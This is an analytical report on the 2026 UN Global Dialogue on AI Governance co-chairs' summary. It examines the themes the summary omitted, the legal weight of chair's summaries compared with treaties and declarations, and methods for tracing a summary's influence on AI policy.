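The text of the G77's July speech confirms the finding, although it lists "respect for international law" and safeguards against discrimination among the essentials. The G77 had been more explicit on 13 May, at a preparatory session on safety and human rights. In response to the human rights theme, it insisted that AI development comply with international law, and it ended by calling for AI that "respects human rights".

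From January to the Dialogue in July, the G77 made at least five statements about the process. Of these five, only the 13 May statement mentions human rights, and it was also the only one for a session with human rights on its agenda. This probably means the G77 accepts human rights as a subject but does not choose it as a priority. Uruguay's delegation, which read out the July text for the bloc, invoked human rights law in its own statement.

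On the other side, the EU wants an approach "grounded in international human rights law". According to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*, an alliance of 41 countries wanted AI governance "firmly anchored" in that law. These governments were asking for much more than for human rights law to be considered.

Whether there was convergence therefore depends on how broadly the claim is read. None of the statements here disputes that human rights matter when people build and use AI, and the co-chairs' wording goes no further than that, but there was no agreement on making human rights law the foundation of global AI rules. The word "emerging" is harder to justify, because the G77's statements show no steady movement towards the EU's position. A more informative sentence would have been: "The EU and others wanted to ground AI governance in human rights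 law, while the Group of 77 and China called for respect for international law and gave priority to development."

The co-chairs' emphasis on children has better support. Romania, Spain, Austria and the EU all spoke about protecting children. World Vision's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026) is a joint appeal by child rights groups and academics for governments to put children's rights at the centre of AI governance. The convergence singles out children's protection from harm, which is part of what civil society wanted. But Sonia Livingstone, speaking for the scientific panel, told the human rights session that restricting children would not solve the problem, and that they also have rights to information, education and participation.

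### Where safety went

None of the four convergences contains the words "safe", "safety", "security", "transparency", "accountability" or "oversight". The co-chairs mention "risks" once and "harms" once, the latter in connection with children.

This is surprising because most groups other than governments put safety first in their written submissions. IT-Online listed transparency, accountability and human oversight among the other high-ranking themes. The convergences otherwise follow the four Geneva sessions fairly closely. The fourth convergence covers the compatibility of different countries' rules but omits safety, the other subject of that session. The third covers human rights but omits transparency, accountability and oversight, which were in the same session.

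Disagreement does not explain these gaps. In July the G77 recognised the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and called transparency, accountability and human oversight essential. Czechia said public trust depends on the same three. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported from Geneva that people "from all sides of the table" stressed transparency, accountability and safety. These themes seem to meet the co-chairs' test for an area of convergence at least as well as human rights does.

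The submission of the Global Digital Justice Forum, one of the five coalitions, shows that "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was a single broad option on the consultation form. People could select it because they were worried about deepfakes, faulty medical software or engineered viruses, so support for it does not show that the co-chairs buried a majority's fear of catastrophe. Some would be content with a strong paragraph on protecting children, while others would find nothing in the convergences about the danger they had in mind.

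### Why an omission does not prove capture

Capture is skew caused by an interested party's power over the process. Several omitted points, including liability, due diligence and corporate accountability, could have cost AI companies money, which gave those companies a motive to oppose them. Governments that use mass surveillance had a motive to oppose the bans. But a motive is not evidence that anyone intervened, and there are several other explanations for the omissions.

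| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Capture | Successive drafts in which a point disappears after one party's comments, despite wide support from others |
| Real disagreement | Statements by governments opposing the point, and an account of the dispute elsewhere in the 18 pages |
| Compression | Specific points missing at similar rates, whoever made them |
| Loss in the session reports | Points that are in the session transcripts but not in the reports to the plenary |
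| Late arrival | A nearly finished draft from before the end of July |
| Limits of the mandate | Omissions concentrated on excluded subjects, such as military uses |

Compression fits much of the evidence, since the G77's specific requests fared only slightly better than civil society's. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, included both "red lines" and "clear accountability" in its own short account of the human rights session.

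Some points may have been lost before the co-chairs began to write. Linda Bonyo reported to the plenary from the human rights session by herself because her Spanish co-chair had left. In a few minutes she covered children, funding, workers, visa refusals, languages, artists and democracy, among other subjects. She did not mention due diligence, liability or red lines, although speakers had raised all three during the Dialogue. If the co-chairs relied heavily on her report, they could have missed these points without anyone asking to remove them.

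That explanation does not account for the missing safety points. Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora, reporting from the safety session, covered independent evaluation, incident reporting, accountability and meaningful human oversight. These points reached the co-chairs in the plenary but do not appear in the convergences. Whatever the cause, they were dropped at a later stage than due diligence was.

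Late arrival is a weak explanation for why the summary omits the red lines, because groups had already asked for them in written submissions that spring. The mandate excludes military uses, which could explain why the two examples about lethal force and targeting are missing, but not why social scoring is. Disagreement among governments is a more plausible reason for omitting a list of bans, and an auditor could test it by reading every government's statement for objections to each ban.

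The evidence so far is compatible with capture but does not favour it over compression and caution. The drafts from July to September, and the comments on them, would be the best evidence for telling these explanations apart. An auditor should look first at transparency and accountability, because governments and civil society both supported them. If a draft included them and one delegation or company asked to delete them, that would be strong evidence of capture. If no draft ever included them, the co-chairs' own choices would be the more likely cause.

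### Publishing the inputs, the coding and the responses

Participants at the Global Network Initiative's Geneva event asked how the organisers use contributions. Several civil society groups there said they had had no chance to engage, and described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Three publications released alongside the next summary would address much of this complaint.

The first is a complete, numbered set of inputs with dates. It should include emailed statements, because the organisers cut off microphones automatically when speakers ran out of time and asked everyone, including those who never got to speak, to send in their text. It should also include written versions of the session reports, so that readers can see at which stage a point disappeared.

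The second is the coding. A spreadsheet could list each distinct point, the contributors who supported or opposed it, and the codes that two coders assigned independently. It should also give the co-chairs' threshold for "convergence". If the threshold were support from all regions and no recorded objection, for example, readers could check whether transparency met it and binding rules did not.

The third is a table of responses, like the UN climate panel's published replies to reviewers' comments. For each point, the co-chairs would give their decision, explain it in one or two sentences, and cite the paragraph of the summary where the point appears. An entry for liability might read: "We left this out of the convergences because three governments objected. Paragraph 31 describes the dispute." If the reason were wrong, those governments or the groups that made the request could say so.

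The work is manageable if staff respond to each distinct point rather than to every submission. For example, responding to 400 distinct points at 15 minutes each would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. Publishing the table with a draft summary two weeks before the final text would also give contributors time to correct mistakes about their positions without giving any of them a veto.

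## What a summary commits anyone to

Nobody who attended the Geneva Dialogue has a legal duty to follow the co-chairs' summary. A treaty needs the consent of states that intend to bind themselves, and no government consented to the summary's wording. Civil society groups still tried to influence it, and CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes their request for bans on some uses of AI. They had good reason to try, because governments can later give a non-binding text more weight by citing it in a resolution, a mandate or a law.

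### When a text becomes a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. The states must also intend to be legally bound. The International Court of Justice (2025), the UN's court for disputes between states, looked for this intention in *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* by considering the terms of the text, the circumstances in which the states drew it up, and their later conduct.

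That case shows how little a title matters. Gabon relied on the "Bata Convention", which it said the two countries' presidents had signed in 1974. The document had ten articles, transferred territory and set a maritime boundary, and the UN had published it in its treaty series. The Court assumed that the presidents had signed it, but still ruled that it was not a treaty. Its main promises depended on later agreements that the two countries never reached, and neither country invoked the convention when they negotiated over the same questions between 1979 and 2003.

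The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on agreements that states do not want to be legally binding. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, Fife (2026) presented the first five conclusions for the Commission's drafting committee. A clause saying that the agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the states intended, unless other parts of the text contradict it.

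A chair's summary does not need such a clause. The Commission's conclusions concern texts that states have agreed on. Participants never agree on a chair's summary, so a court would have no shared intention to look for.

### The minutes that bound Bahrain

The hardest case for this rule is *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain (Qatar v. Bahrain)* (1994), in which the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement.

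Qatar and Bahrain both claimed several islands and shoals, and Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. In December 1987 Qatar and Bahrain accepted a Saudi proposal to send the whole dispute to the Court. A committee of the three countries held six formal meetings in 1988 but did not settle how to put the question to the judges. At a Gulf summit in Doha in 1990, Qatar accepted Bahrain's proposed wording for the question. The three foreign ministers signed a short document headed "Minutes", which gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution. After that, the parties could go to the Court. Qatar did so in July 1991, without Bahrain.

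Bahrain argued that the minutes were only a record of negotiations, like the committee's earlier minutes. Its foreign minister said he had never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. He added that under Bahrain's constitution, a treaty about its territory could take effect only after it became law.

The judges rejected this by 15 votes to 1. They found that the ministers had listed commitments their governments accepted, some of which applied immediately, and that the minutes did not "merely give an account of discussions and summarize points of agreement and disagreement". Having signed the minutes, Bahrain's minister could not later claim that he had meant only to record a political understanding. Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes with the UN made no difference.

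The judges read the minutes differently. *Case concerning Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, reports that Judge Oda dissented because he thought neither country had authorised the other to apply to the Court alone. Judge Valticos, who voted with the majority, found the wording ambiguous. The Court gave both countries five months to submit the whole dispute, and in 1995 it ruled that Qatar's case could go ahead. Bahrain then had to defend itself in a case it had tried to stop, largely because of minutes that its minister had regarded as a record of a meeting.

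The Doha minutes had several features that the Geneva summary lacks:

| | Doha minutes, 1990 | Co-Chairs' Summary, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind the text | Three foreign ministers, who signed it for their governments | Two co-chairs, who issued it on their own authority |
| Main verb | The parties "agreed" | The co-chairs "observed" |
| Content | Steps for two named states to take, with a date | Four "areas of emerging convergence" |
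| What a state undertakes | To let the mediation continue until May 1991, and then accept the route to the Court | Nothing |

The combination of features matters more than any one of them. The Court assumed that the presidents had signed the Bata Convention and still found that it wasn't a treaty. The verb "agreed" would not be enough by itself either. In its Chair's Summary from Bletchley, the UK government wrote that countries had "committed" to state-led evaluation of AI models, but the other countries had not signed it. Even if they had, the promise applied "depending on their circumstances", which leaves a court very little to enforce. Organisers who want to avoid a dispute like Bahrain's have good reason not to ask ministers to sign a record of what they agreed.

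The later conduct of the states decided the Bata case but hardly mattered in the Doha one, because the Doha minutes were clear enough for the judges to rely on the wording. The Bata text was unclear, and the Court had no record from the time of the 1974 meeting to explain it. A court could therefore use a reliable summary by the chair as evidence of what governments meant by another text they signed at the same meeting, but the summary itself would not create an obligation.

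A chair can also make promises for its own government. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A host government that wrote an equally clear promise into its summary might be bound too. The UK's promise at Bletchley to "act to progress the conclusions reached at the Summit" is far too vague to bind it.

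### From a summary to a treaty

| Text | What it commits someone to | Who can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | Nothing, apart from promises the chair makes for itself | Critics of the chair, and a court only in rare cases |
| Negotiated declaration | A political promise by each state that joins | Other signatories, parliaments, campaigners and the press |
| Company pledge | The company's own promise, and nothing from any state | Customers and investors; regulators, where a law applies |
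| General Assembly resolution | Decisions about the UN's own work, and mostly recommendations for states | The Assembly, for UN staff; other governments, politically |
| Treaty | Legal duties for each state that has consented, once the treaty is in force | Other parties, and a court if the states have accepted its authority |

Negotiated declarations normally create only political promises, but they can be legally binding. In the Doha case, the judges repeated an earlier ruling that nothing in international law prevents a joint communiqué from being a binding agreement. Governments therefore often add a clause stating that a declaration is not binding.

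Company pledges do not commit any state, and the International Law Commission left private bodies out of its draft conclusions. The UK reported that companies at Bletchley agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models, but it gave no dates and did not define "appropriate". A consumer regulator can sometimes act if a company misleads its customers about such a promise.

Companies can also turn a general pledge into an arrangement with a particular agency. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The center can then complain about a specific company that does not cooperate, but whether it can force the company to cooperate depends on the agreement's terms.

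In its resolutions, the UN General Assembly gives orders to the UN but mostly makes requests of governments. The difference shows in the verbs of resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Dialogue and the scientific panel. The Assembly "requires" candidates for the panel to disclose conflicts of interest and "requests" staff support from the Secretary-General, but only "encourages" states, companies and foundations to contribute money. A government that gives nothing has not broken the resolution, even though the UN set aside no new money from its regular budget for the Dialogue.

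Treaties bind only the states that consent to them. The UK reported in the Bletchley Chair's Summary that it and other nations welcomed the negotiations on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but this did not oblige any of them to join. The UK signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, ten months later in September 2024. A signatory takes on the treaty's full duties only after it ratifies and the treaty comes into force.

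Even then, another country may have no court where it can bring a case. The convention leaves parties to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and Qatar and Bahrain disagreed about whether they had.

### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

A text can have political consequences even if no court will enforce it. France ended its AI Action Summit in February 2025 with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, even though the statement was not legally binding and they could have signed it and then ignored it.

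The American and British governments presumably expected signing to have disadvantages for them. Vice President Vance had warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and critics could have cited an American signature against that policy. The British government agreed with much of the statement but objected that it lacked practical clarity and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

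Refusing to sign also carried risks. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the UK was damaging its credibility as a leader on safe AI, only 15 months after the Bletchley summit. Some commentators suspected that Britain was following Washington, though the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons. If they were right, Britain cared more about its relationship with the US than about the wording. The refusals therefore show that signing mattered politically, but not exactly which consequences each government had in mind.

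The US does not object to non-binding texts in general, and has signed one whose content it liked. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026, at a summit it hosted in Washington, the US signed a joint statement with 34 other countries in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

If France had published only a chair's summary in 2025, neither government would have had anything to refuse. Roughly this happened in Geneva a year later, when López and Tammsaar wrote that AI governance needs stronger international cooperation, although the US had rejected global governance of AI. American officials did not have to sign that sentence, reject it or explain their position.

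A summary makes it easier for a sceptical government to attend than a signed statement does, but readers learn less about that government's position. After Geneva, they had to find and read each government's speech, because there was no list of signatories to check as there had been after Paris.

### How a summary can gain weight later

Summaries can become soft law, meaning norms that are not legally binding but shape conduct or later law. This usually happens because another body uses the text.

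When a resolution mentions a summary, the choice of verb makes a big difference. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”*, adopted as decision 55/488 on 7 September 2001, states that both terms express "neither approval nor disapproval". If a resolution "takes note of" a chair's summary, a campaigner cannot truthfully claim that the Assembly backed it. "Welcomes" is more favourable, which is why four governments fought over it at the climate conference in Katowice.

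Neither verb makes a summary legally binding. But a mention in a resolution gives diplomats an official document to cite, which may make it easier to bring up the summary again in the next negotiation.

Resolution 79/325 gave the Geneva summary a role before anyone wrote it. Paragraph 8 instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, "taking into account" the earlier summaries and contributions from other groups. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The UN announced the appointment of the new co-chairs, who will do this work, on 16 October 2026.

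"Taking into account" the summary means considering it, but still allows departing from it. In practice, a list of four convergences is a convenient starting point. A government that wants human oversight among the common understandings will have to find support for it elsewhere, because López and Tammsaar left it out of the list. A government that opposes the idea could claim that there was no convergence on it in Geneva. This would be a poor argument, since many speakers supported oversight, but somebody would have to go back to the speeches to refute it.

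Paragraph 9 of the resolution gives the Dialogue another route to influence by encouraging UN agencies to consider its contributions in their capacity-building work. An agency that wants money for computing centres in poorer countries could quote the second convergence in its funding proposal.

A summary can also be proposed as input to another meeting without a mandate. Without needing any government's approval, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) suggested that "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", the co-chairs' summary of the agency's own July 2025 meeting in Geneva, could be useful input for the UN Dialogue a year later.

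The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice drafted it much as a chair drafts a summary. The AI Act gives the Code legal weight, and without such a law the same text would be advice.

Fife also reported that a non-binding agreement between states can have binding effects in domestic law. Some members of his committee pointed out that such an agreement can help to interpret an existing treaty by showing how the parties understand it. A chair's summary is weaker evidence of that understanding because the parties did not agree on the text, which shows what the chair thought they believed.

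Governments do not automatically carry forward even the texts they have agreed on. In May 2026, G7 ministers met as the group updated its Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, under which companies describe how they manage risks. The G7 leaders' texts the following month did not mention the process.

### Should forums negotiate their outputs?

The first argument against negotiating is that a minister can admit to doubts about national policy more easily if no one is trying to turn the discussion into a commitment. International law gives negotiators some protection, since the Court will not hold a state to concessions it offered in direct talks that failed. But this rule, which dates from 1927, applies only in court and doesn't stop a rival government or a journalist from quoting the concession.

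Negotiation is also slow. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, governments started work on the Dialogue's founding resolution in January 2025. They adopted the four-page text in late August, more than seven months later, and AI models change a good deal in that time. The co-chairs published their 18-page summary nine weeks after the Geneva meeting. The comparison is a little unfair, because the resolution created two new institutions and governments had more at stake.

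Another advantage of summaries is that they can cover a wider range of views than a negotiated text. A small country's UN mission may have one diplomat for all digital subjects, who cannot attend weeks of drafting sessions. Companies and civil society groups can speak at the Dialogue, but they have no vote on the wording when governments negotiate. A chair's summary can include their views, along with disputes that negotiators would probably delete.

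Supporters of negotiation think summaries produce talk without results. A chair can report that everyone favours safety testing without obliging anyone to do it. With a negotiated text, each government has to decide whether to accept the promise, and others can see its answer and quote it later. Officials also have to clear the wording with their ministries, so the people who would carry out the promise are more likely to know about it.

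Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, made the most detailed proposal for negotiating the Dialogue's results. They work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and Norway funded the paper. They wanted governments to negotiate a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes:

1. a common framework for testing the most advanced models;
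2. a declaration on AI and the integrity of information;
3. a framework for sharing access to computing power, data and skills;
4. guidelines for governments' own use of AI;
5. a mechanism to make different countries' rules compatible;
6. a paper on how existing institutions could divide the work.

The process would take 24 months. In the first six, governments would consult and endorse the list of annexes. A year of roundtables would follow, with an interim report from the chair and technical briefs from the scientific panel. In the last six months, governments would negotiate a draft and send the result to the General Assembly. If the process had started in January 2026, it would have finished in January 2028, during the Assembly session that is due to review the Global Digital Compact and can decide whether the Dialogue continues.

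Camelli and de Mooij took the objections seriously. They wanted the first Dialogue to encourage frank discussion, since "nothing is being negotiated", and to leave drafting until later because many small missions could not cope with it sooner. But they also wanted the co-chairs to secure political agreement on the six annexes at that first meeting. This weakens their proposal, because delegates who have to help confirm what governments will negotiate next are already negotiating and will speak less frankly.

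They were also unclear about how firm the commitments would be. They described the information annex as a set of "enforceable expectations" for platforms and governments, but later wrote that the annexes in the minimum version of the roadmap would be "frameworks rather than binding obligations". Governments might accept the second description more readily. A company would want to know which one applied before it agreed to take part.

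The UN's own negotiations suggest that governments would have chosen the softer version. The drafts of paragraph 8 became less demanding over the summer of 2025:

| Version | What governments would work towards |
|---|---|
| June draft | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| July draft | A negotiated declaration, which other groups could also endorse |
| Resolution adopted in August | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

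The United Nations draft from June named a resolution, the most formal result. The July draft, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), named a declaration instead, and the final text does not name any kind of document. These changes show how much governments care about the form of a text, even though neither a resolution nor a declaration would normally have created legal duties for states. They do not show which governments objected.

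The resolution still leaves room for a negotiated result in 2027, since governments have to "agree" on the common understandings. It also weakens the argument that the Geneva meeting was free of negotiation, because delegates knew the next co-chairs would have to consider the summary and so already had a reason to be careful about what they said.

A forum seeking signatures from nearly every country has to ask for less or wait longer, so a smaller group can commit itself faster. China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it a year later, according to Tanner and colleagues. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva Dialogue the same month but did not sign anything.

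The UN's best option is probably to negotiate a short text on a subject where governments are close to agreement and leave the rest to a chair's summary. Ayalew and colleagues, writing on EJIL: Talk!, think access to AI technology is the one recurring theme from Geneva that could lead to commitments. Governments could, for example, negotiate two pages on sharing computing power and training, while the co-chairs summarized the disputes over human rights and binding rules. The co-chairs would need to keep the two texts separate and list signatories only on the first. Otherwise a government might refuse to join the agreement on access because it disliked the co-chairs' account of the other disputes.

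## Tracing a summary's influence on policy

Organisers like to take credit when a government does something their summary mentioned. Sometimes they deserve it, but officials may have made their plans before the meeting or got the idea from somebody else. A researcher needs dates, drafts and a clear definition of influence to tell these cases apart.

### Three kinds of use

Studies of how governments use research usually distinguish between three kinds of use:

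- **Deciding a policy:** officials choose something they would not otherwise have chosen. For example, a ministry reads that safety tests miss many failures in smaller languages, and pays for tests in its own language before buying a chatbot.
- **Changing how officials think:** officials learn a concept or start to take a problem seriously, but no single decision depends on it.
- **Justifying a choice already made:** officials cite the text to defend something they had decided to do anyway.

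The American sociologist Carol Weiss, who did much of the early work on this subject in the 1970s, found that officials could rarely name a study that had decided a policy. Ideas from research reached them slowly, through colleagues, newspapers and conferences, until nobody remembered the source. She called this "knowledge creep". Such changes in thinking leave few traces, but officials cite their sources when they defend a decision in public. A researcher who only counts citations will therefore mostly find research that was used to justify decisions.

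In November 2026, for example, António Guterres proposed a global fund to help countries build AI capacity at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He also praised a report on AI capacity that the UN's scientific panel had published the day before (ABC Color, *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA*, 2026). He could not have got the idea for the fund from that report, because a UN advisory body had recommended one in September 2024, and he said in remarks the United Nations published that month that he fully supported the body's recommendations. By September 2025 he had also submitted a report on ways to pay for AI capacity, as he mentioned in the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*.

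This is not dishonest. A finance minister who heard the speech might read the panel's report and decide to contribute, in which case Guterres's justification would have led to someone else's decision.

### A ladder of evidence

| Evidence | What it looks like | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A government names the text or the meeting | Somebody there had heard of it |
| Citation | A government uses the text to support a particular claim | Somebody found it useful in an argument, perhaps after the decision |
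| Borrowed wording | A distinctive phrase or list turns up in a later text | The later drafter used the text, or both drafters used the same source |
| A decision that would have differed | Officials changed a plan because of the text | The text affected policy |

Borrowed wording is the easiest of the four to misread. The fourth convergence in the Geneva Co-Chairs' Summary is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Two months after the summary's release, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that "No actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization" can manage all the risks alone.

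Similar wording is weak evidence of copying when earlier examples exist. At the first meeting of the UN's scientific panel, months before the Geneva Dialogue, Guterres said that "no company and no field of research can see the full picture alone", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Diplomats often use sentences like this. An unusual number, an odd choice of examples or a repeated mistake is much better evidence, because two drafters are unlikely to arrive at it separately.

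The strongest claim, that a summary changed a policy decision, requires an account of what officials would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but a researcher can look at what the officials planned beforehand, whether the plan changed afterwards, and who else was asking for the same change. The researcher can also look for similar governments that never received the summary. If they made the same decision, the summary probably didn't matter much.

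### What followed Bletchley

The best-known results of the Bletchley summit are the government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States set up the first two, but the chair's texts of 2 November 2023 could not have prompted either. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the UK's institute a week earlier, and the US announced its own on 1 November. In its chair's statement on safety testing, the UK government wrote that it "has launched" its institute.

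Other governments set up institutes later, so the texts could have influenced them. Japan opened one in February 2024. At the Seoul summit in May, 11 governments agreed that their new agencies would share information and research, as The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reported. Canada opened its institute in November.

The chair had reported in November that governments planned to invest in public testing, so the prediction was correct. But ministers had also met their British and American counterparts in person, and the UK had promised to help other countries develop their own capability. A Canadian official could have learned much more from a week with the British institute's staff than from the chair's statement. A memo in which an official used the statement to ask for money would be good evidence that the statement itself had an effect.

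Governments sometimes credit the wrong text. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's industry department, traces the network of institutes, the report series and companies' safety commitments to the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue* (2023) says that leaders who signed the Bletchley Declaration emphasised testing models "against a range of critical national security and societal risks". That phrase comes almost word for word from the chair's statement on testing, which involved only 11 governments, not from the declaration. Canadian officials may have copied it from the statement or from a British press release that used the same phrase. A researcher who trusted the attribution would credit the negotiated declaration with something the chair wrote.

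The International AI Safety Report is more clearly connected to a chair's text. On 2 November 2023 the UK published another chair's statement, which announced a report on the state of the science and named Yoshua Bengio to lead it. He published an interim edition six months later. Canadian and British ministers later agreed that their institutes should work together on future reports of this kind, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*.

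However, the UK had decided to commission the report and was going to pay for the secretariat. It used the chair's statement to announce that decision. The report would probably exist even if the government had announced it in a press release, so this is stronger evidence that a host can use a summit to start a project than that a summary can persuade anyone.

The institutes have lasted better than the texts. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, calls their network one of the most tangible policy innovations of the summits. By contrast, the 2025 Paris statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, only mentions the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which is the weakest form of influence. Its signatories "commend" their role and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there.

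### Citations of the International AI Safety Report

The report by Bengio and his colleagues makes no policy recommendations for governments to follow, so it makes more sense to measure its influence by looking at how officials used each citation.

The Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains AI risks using the report's division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. Officials who learn to sort risks this way may notice ones they had overlooked, so the citation is slight evidence of a change in thinking. Australia also concludes from the report's uncertainty about future progress that developers and policymakers need to manage risks. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is Australia's rather than the report's, and the page does not connect it to any new law or spending.

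A more consequential example comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the most capable models, and a group of academics agreed to advise him on what to do instead. Their June 2025 report on frontier AI policy cited the International AI Safety Report and used its three categories of risk. Their main advice concerned transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

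State senator Scott Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a bill covering whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, about three weeks after "The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" came out, he amended the bill to require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that September, and legislators credited the working group behind the report in the bill's opening findings.

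The dates, the change in the draft and the credit are good evidence that the Californian academics influenced the law. They are much weaker evidence that the International AI Safety Report did, because it was one of many sources for an intermediate document. Wiener had also written the bill that Newsom vetoed, which contained duties similar to the ones he added in July, so he did not need an international assessment to give him the idea. The academics probably affected what Newsom was willing to sign, and the Safety Report helped them describe the risks.

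Shared authors make influence even harder to trace. Bengio worked on both the Safety Report and the EU's Code of Practice, so an argument that appears in both may have come from him each time, not passed from the Report to the Code.

### Research money and the Singapore Consensus

The most direct evidence of the Singapore Consensus's influence would be a funder who chose projects because of it. A call for proposals that named the Consensus would count as a citation, but to show that the Consensus changed a decision, the funder would also have to explain which projects it would have supported otherwise.

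There is little public evidence of this kind. Finlay names the Consensus in her article, but as one of several efforts that have been "largely moving in isolation". The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which announced £15 million of research funding in July 2025, three months after the first Singapore meeting. The project's subjects overlap with those of the Consensus, but the institute has its own research agenda, which could explain the overlap.

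Some overlap between a funder's priorities and the Singapore Consensus is almost unavoidable, because the Consensus drew on earlier lists and looked for priorities that many researchers shared. A funder who consulted the same researchers would choose many of the same subjects without reading the document. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a funder started supporting a neglected subject soon after the Consensus appeared and explained why.

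### An expert report that led to a new panel

At least one non-negotiated UN text has a stronger claim to influence, namely *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN's earlier advisory body. Guterres told the scientific panel's members that the advisory body had recommended "the creation of this very Panel". Governments also created the yearly Global Dialogue, which resembles the policy dialogue that the body had proposed. Taken alone, this evidence would suggest that the report succeeded in shaping policy.

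The advisory body published its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised both a panel and a Dialogue. The Compact's first draft, from April, already contained both, so the final report cannot have given them the idea.

The advisory body's interim report, from December 2023, is a better candidate. It suggested that the UN assess AI regularly, somewhat as the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does for climate change. But others had proposed an "IPCC for AI" well before then, and UN officials worked on both the Compact and the advisory body. The interim report may have added support for an existing idea.

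Governments did not accept every recommendation. The same list had included the fund that Guterres was still proposing in Bridgetown. The fund would cost far more than a panel of 40 scientists. That may explain why it took longer, and it suggests that cost limited the advisory body's influence.

### The "Ten Pillars" and the UN themes

On 10 July 2025 the ITU held a one-day AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva. Its co-chairs, Al Mesmar and Bouverot, summed it up in ten short points, which the ITU calls the "Ten Pillars for AI Governance". They wrote that the pillars reflected "the co-chairs' vision" and also that they represented the commitment of diverse stakeholders, but only the first description is safe to rely on.

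The ITU was keen for the UN to use the text and offered it in the foreword to its annual report, in a note and above the text of the pillars.

The UN appears at first to have accepted the offer. The table compares each pillar with the themes that governments set in resolution 79/325 and with the four areas of convergence that López and Tammsaar listed a year later.

| Pillar | Closest theme in the UN resolution | In the UN convergences? |
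|---|---|---|
| 1. From principles to practice | None | No |
| 2. Participation of all groups | None | Yes |
| 3. Transparency | Transparency, accountability and human oversight | No |
| 4. Inclusion that goes beyond access | Capacity gaps | Yes |
| 5. Capacity for all countries | Capacity gaps | Yes |
| 6. Environmental effects | None | No |
| 7. Uses in health, education and farming | Social and economic implications, loosely | No |
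| 8. Standards and safety tools | Safe, secure and trustworthy systems | No |
| 9. Computing power and large models | Capacity gaps; safe systems | Partly |
| 10. Compatible and adaptable rules | Compatibility of governance approaches | Yes |

Seven of the ten pillars have a related theme in the resolution, which governments adopted about seven weeks after the pillars appeared. But governments had promised in the 2024 Compact to hold a Dialogue, as Tanner and colleagues note, and the pillars came out near the end of the negotiations over its terms. A researcher could compare the themes in the final text with those in the June draft, which predates the pillars, because any theme already in that draft cannot have come from them.

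The ITU's offer came later still. Its annual report describes the August resolution, so the ITU must have written that part after governments had fixed the themes. López and Tammsaar then had to cover those themes in Geneva whether or not they had read the pillars, so the programme would have included capacity, transparency and compatible rules even if Al Mesmar and Bouverot had published nothing.

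The pillars also continue older discussions. In *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*, Digital Watch lists four themes from the ITU's previous annual meeting: responsible frameworks, compatibility between systems and rules, technical standards, and sharing resources. At least three pillars cover much the same topics. Two UN documents can easily resemble each other because both draw on ten years of meetings about the digital divide.

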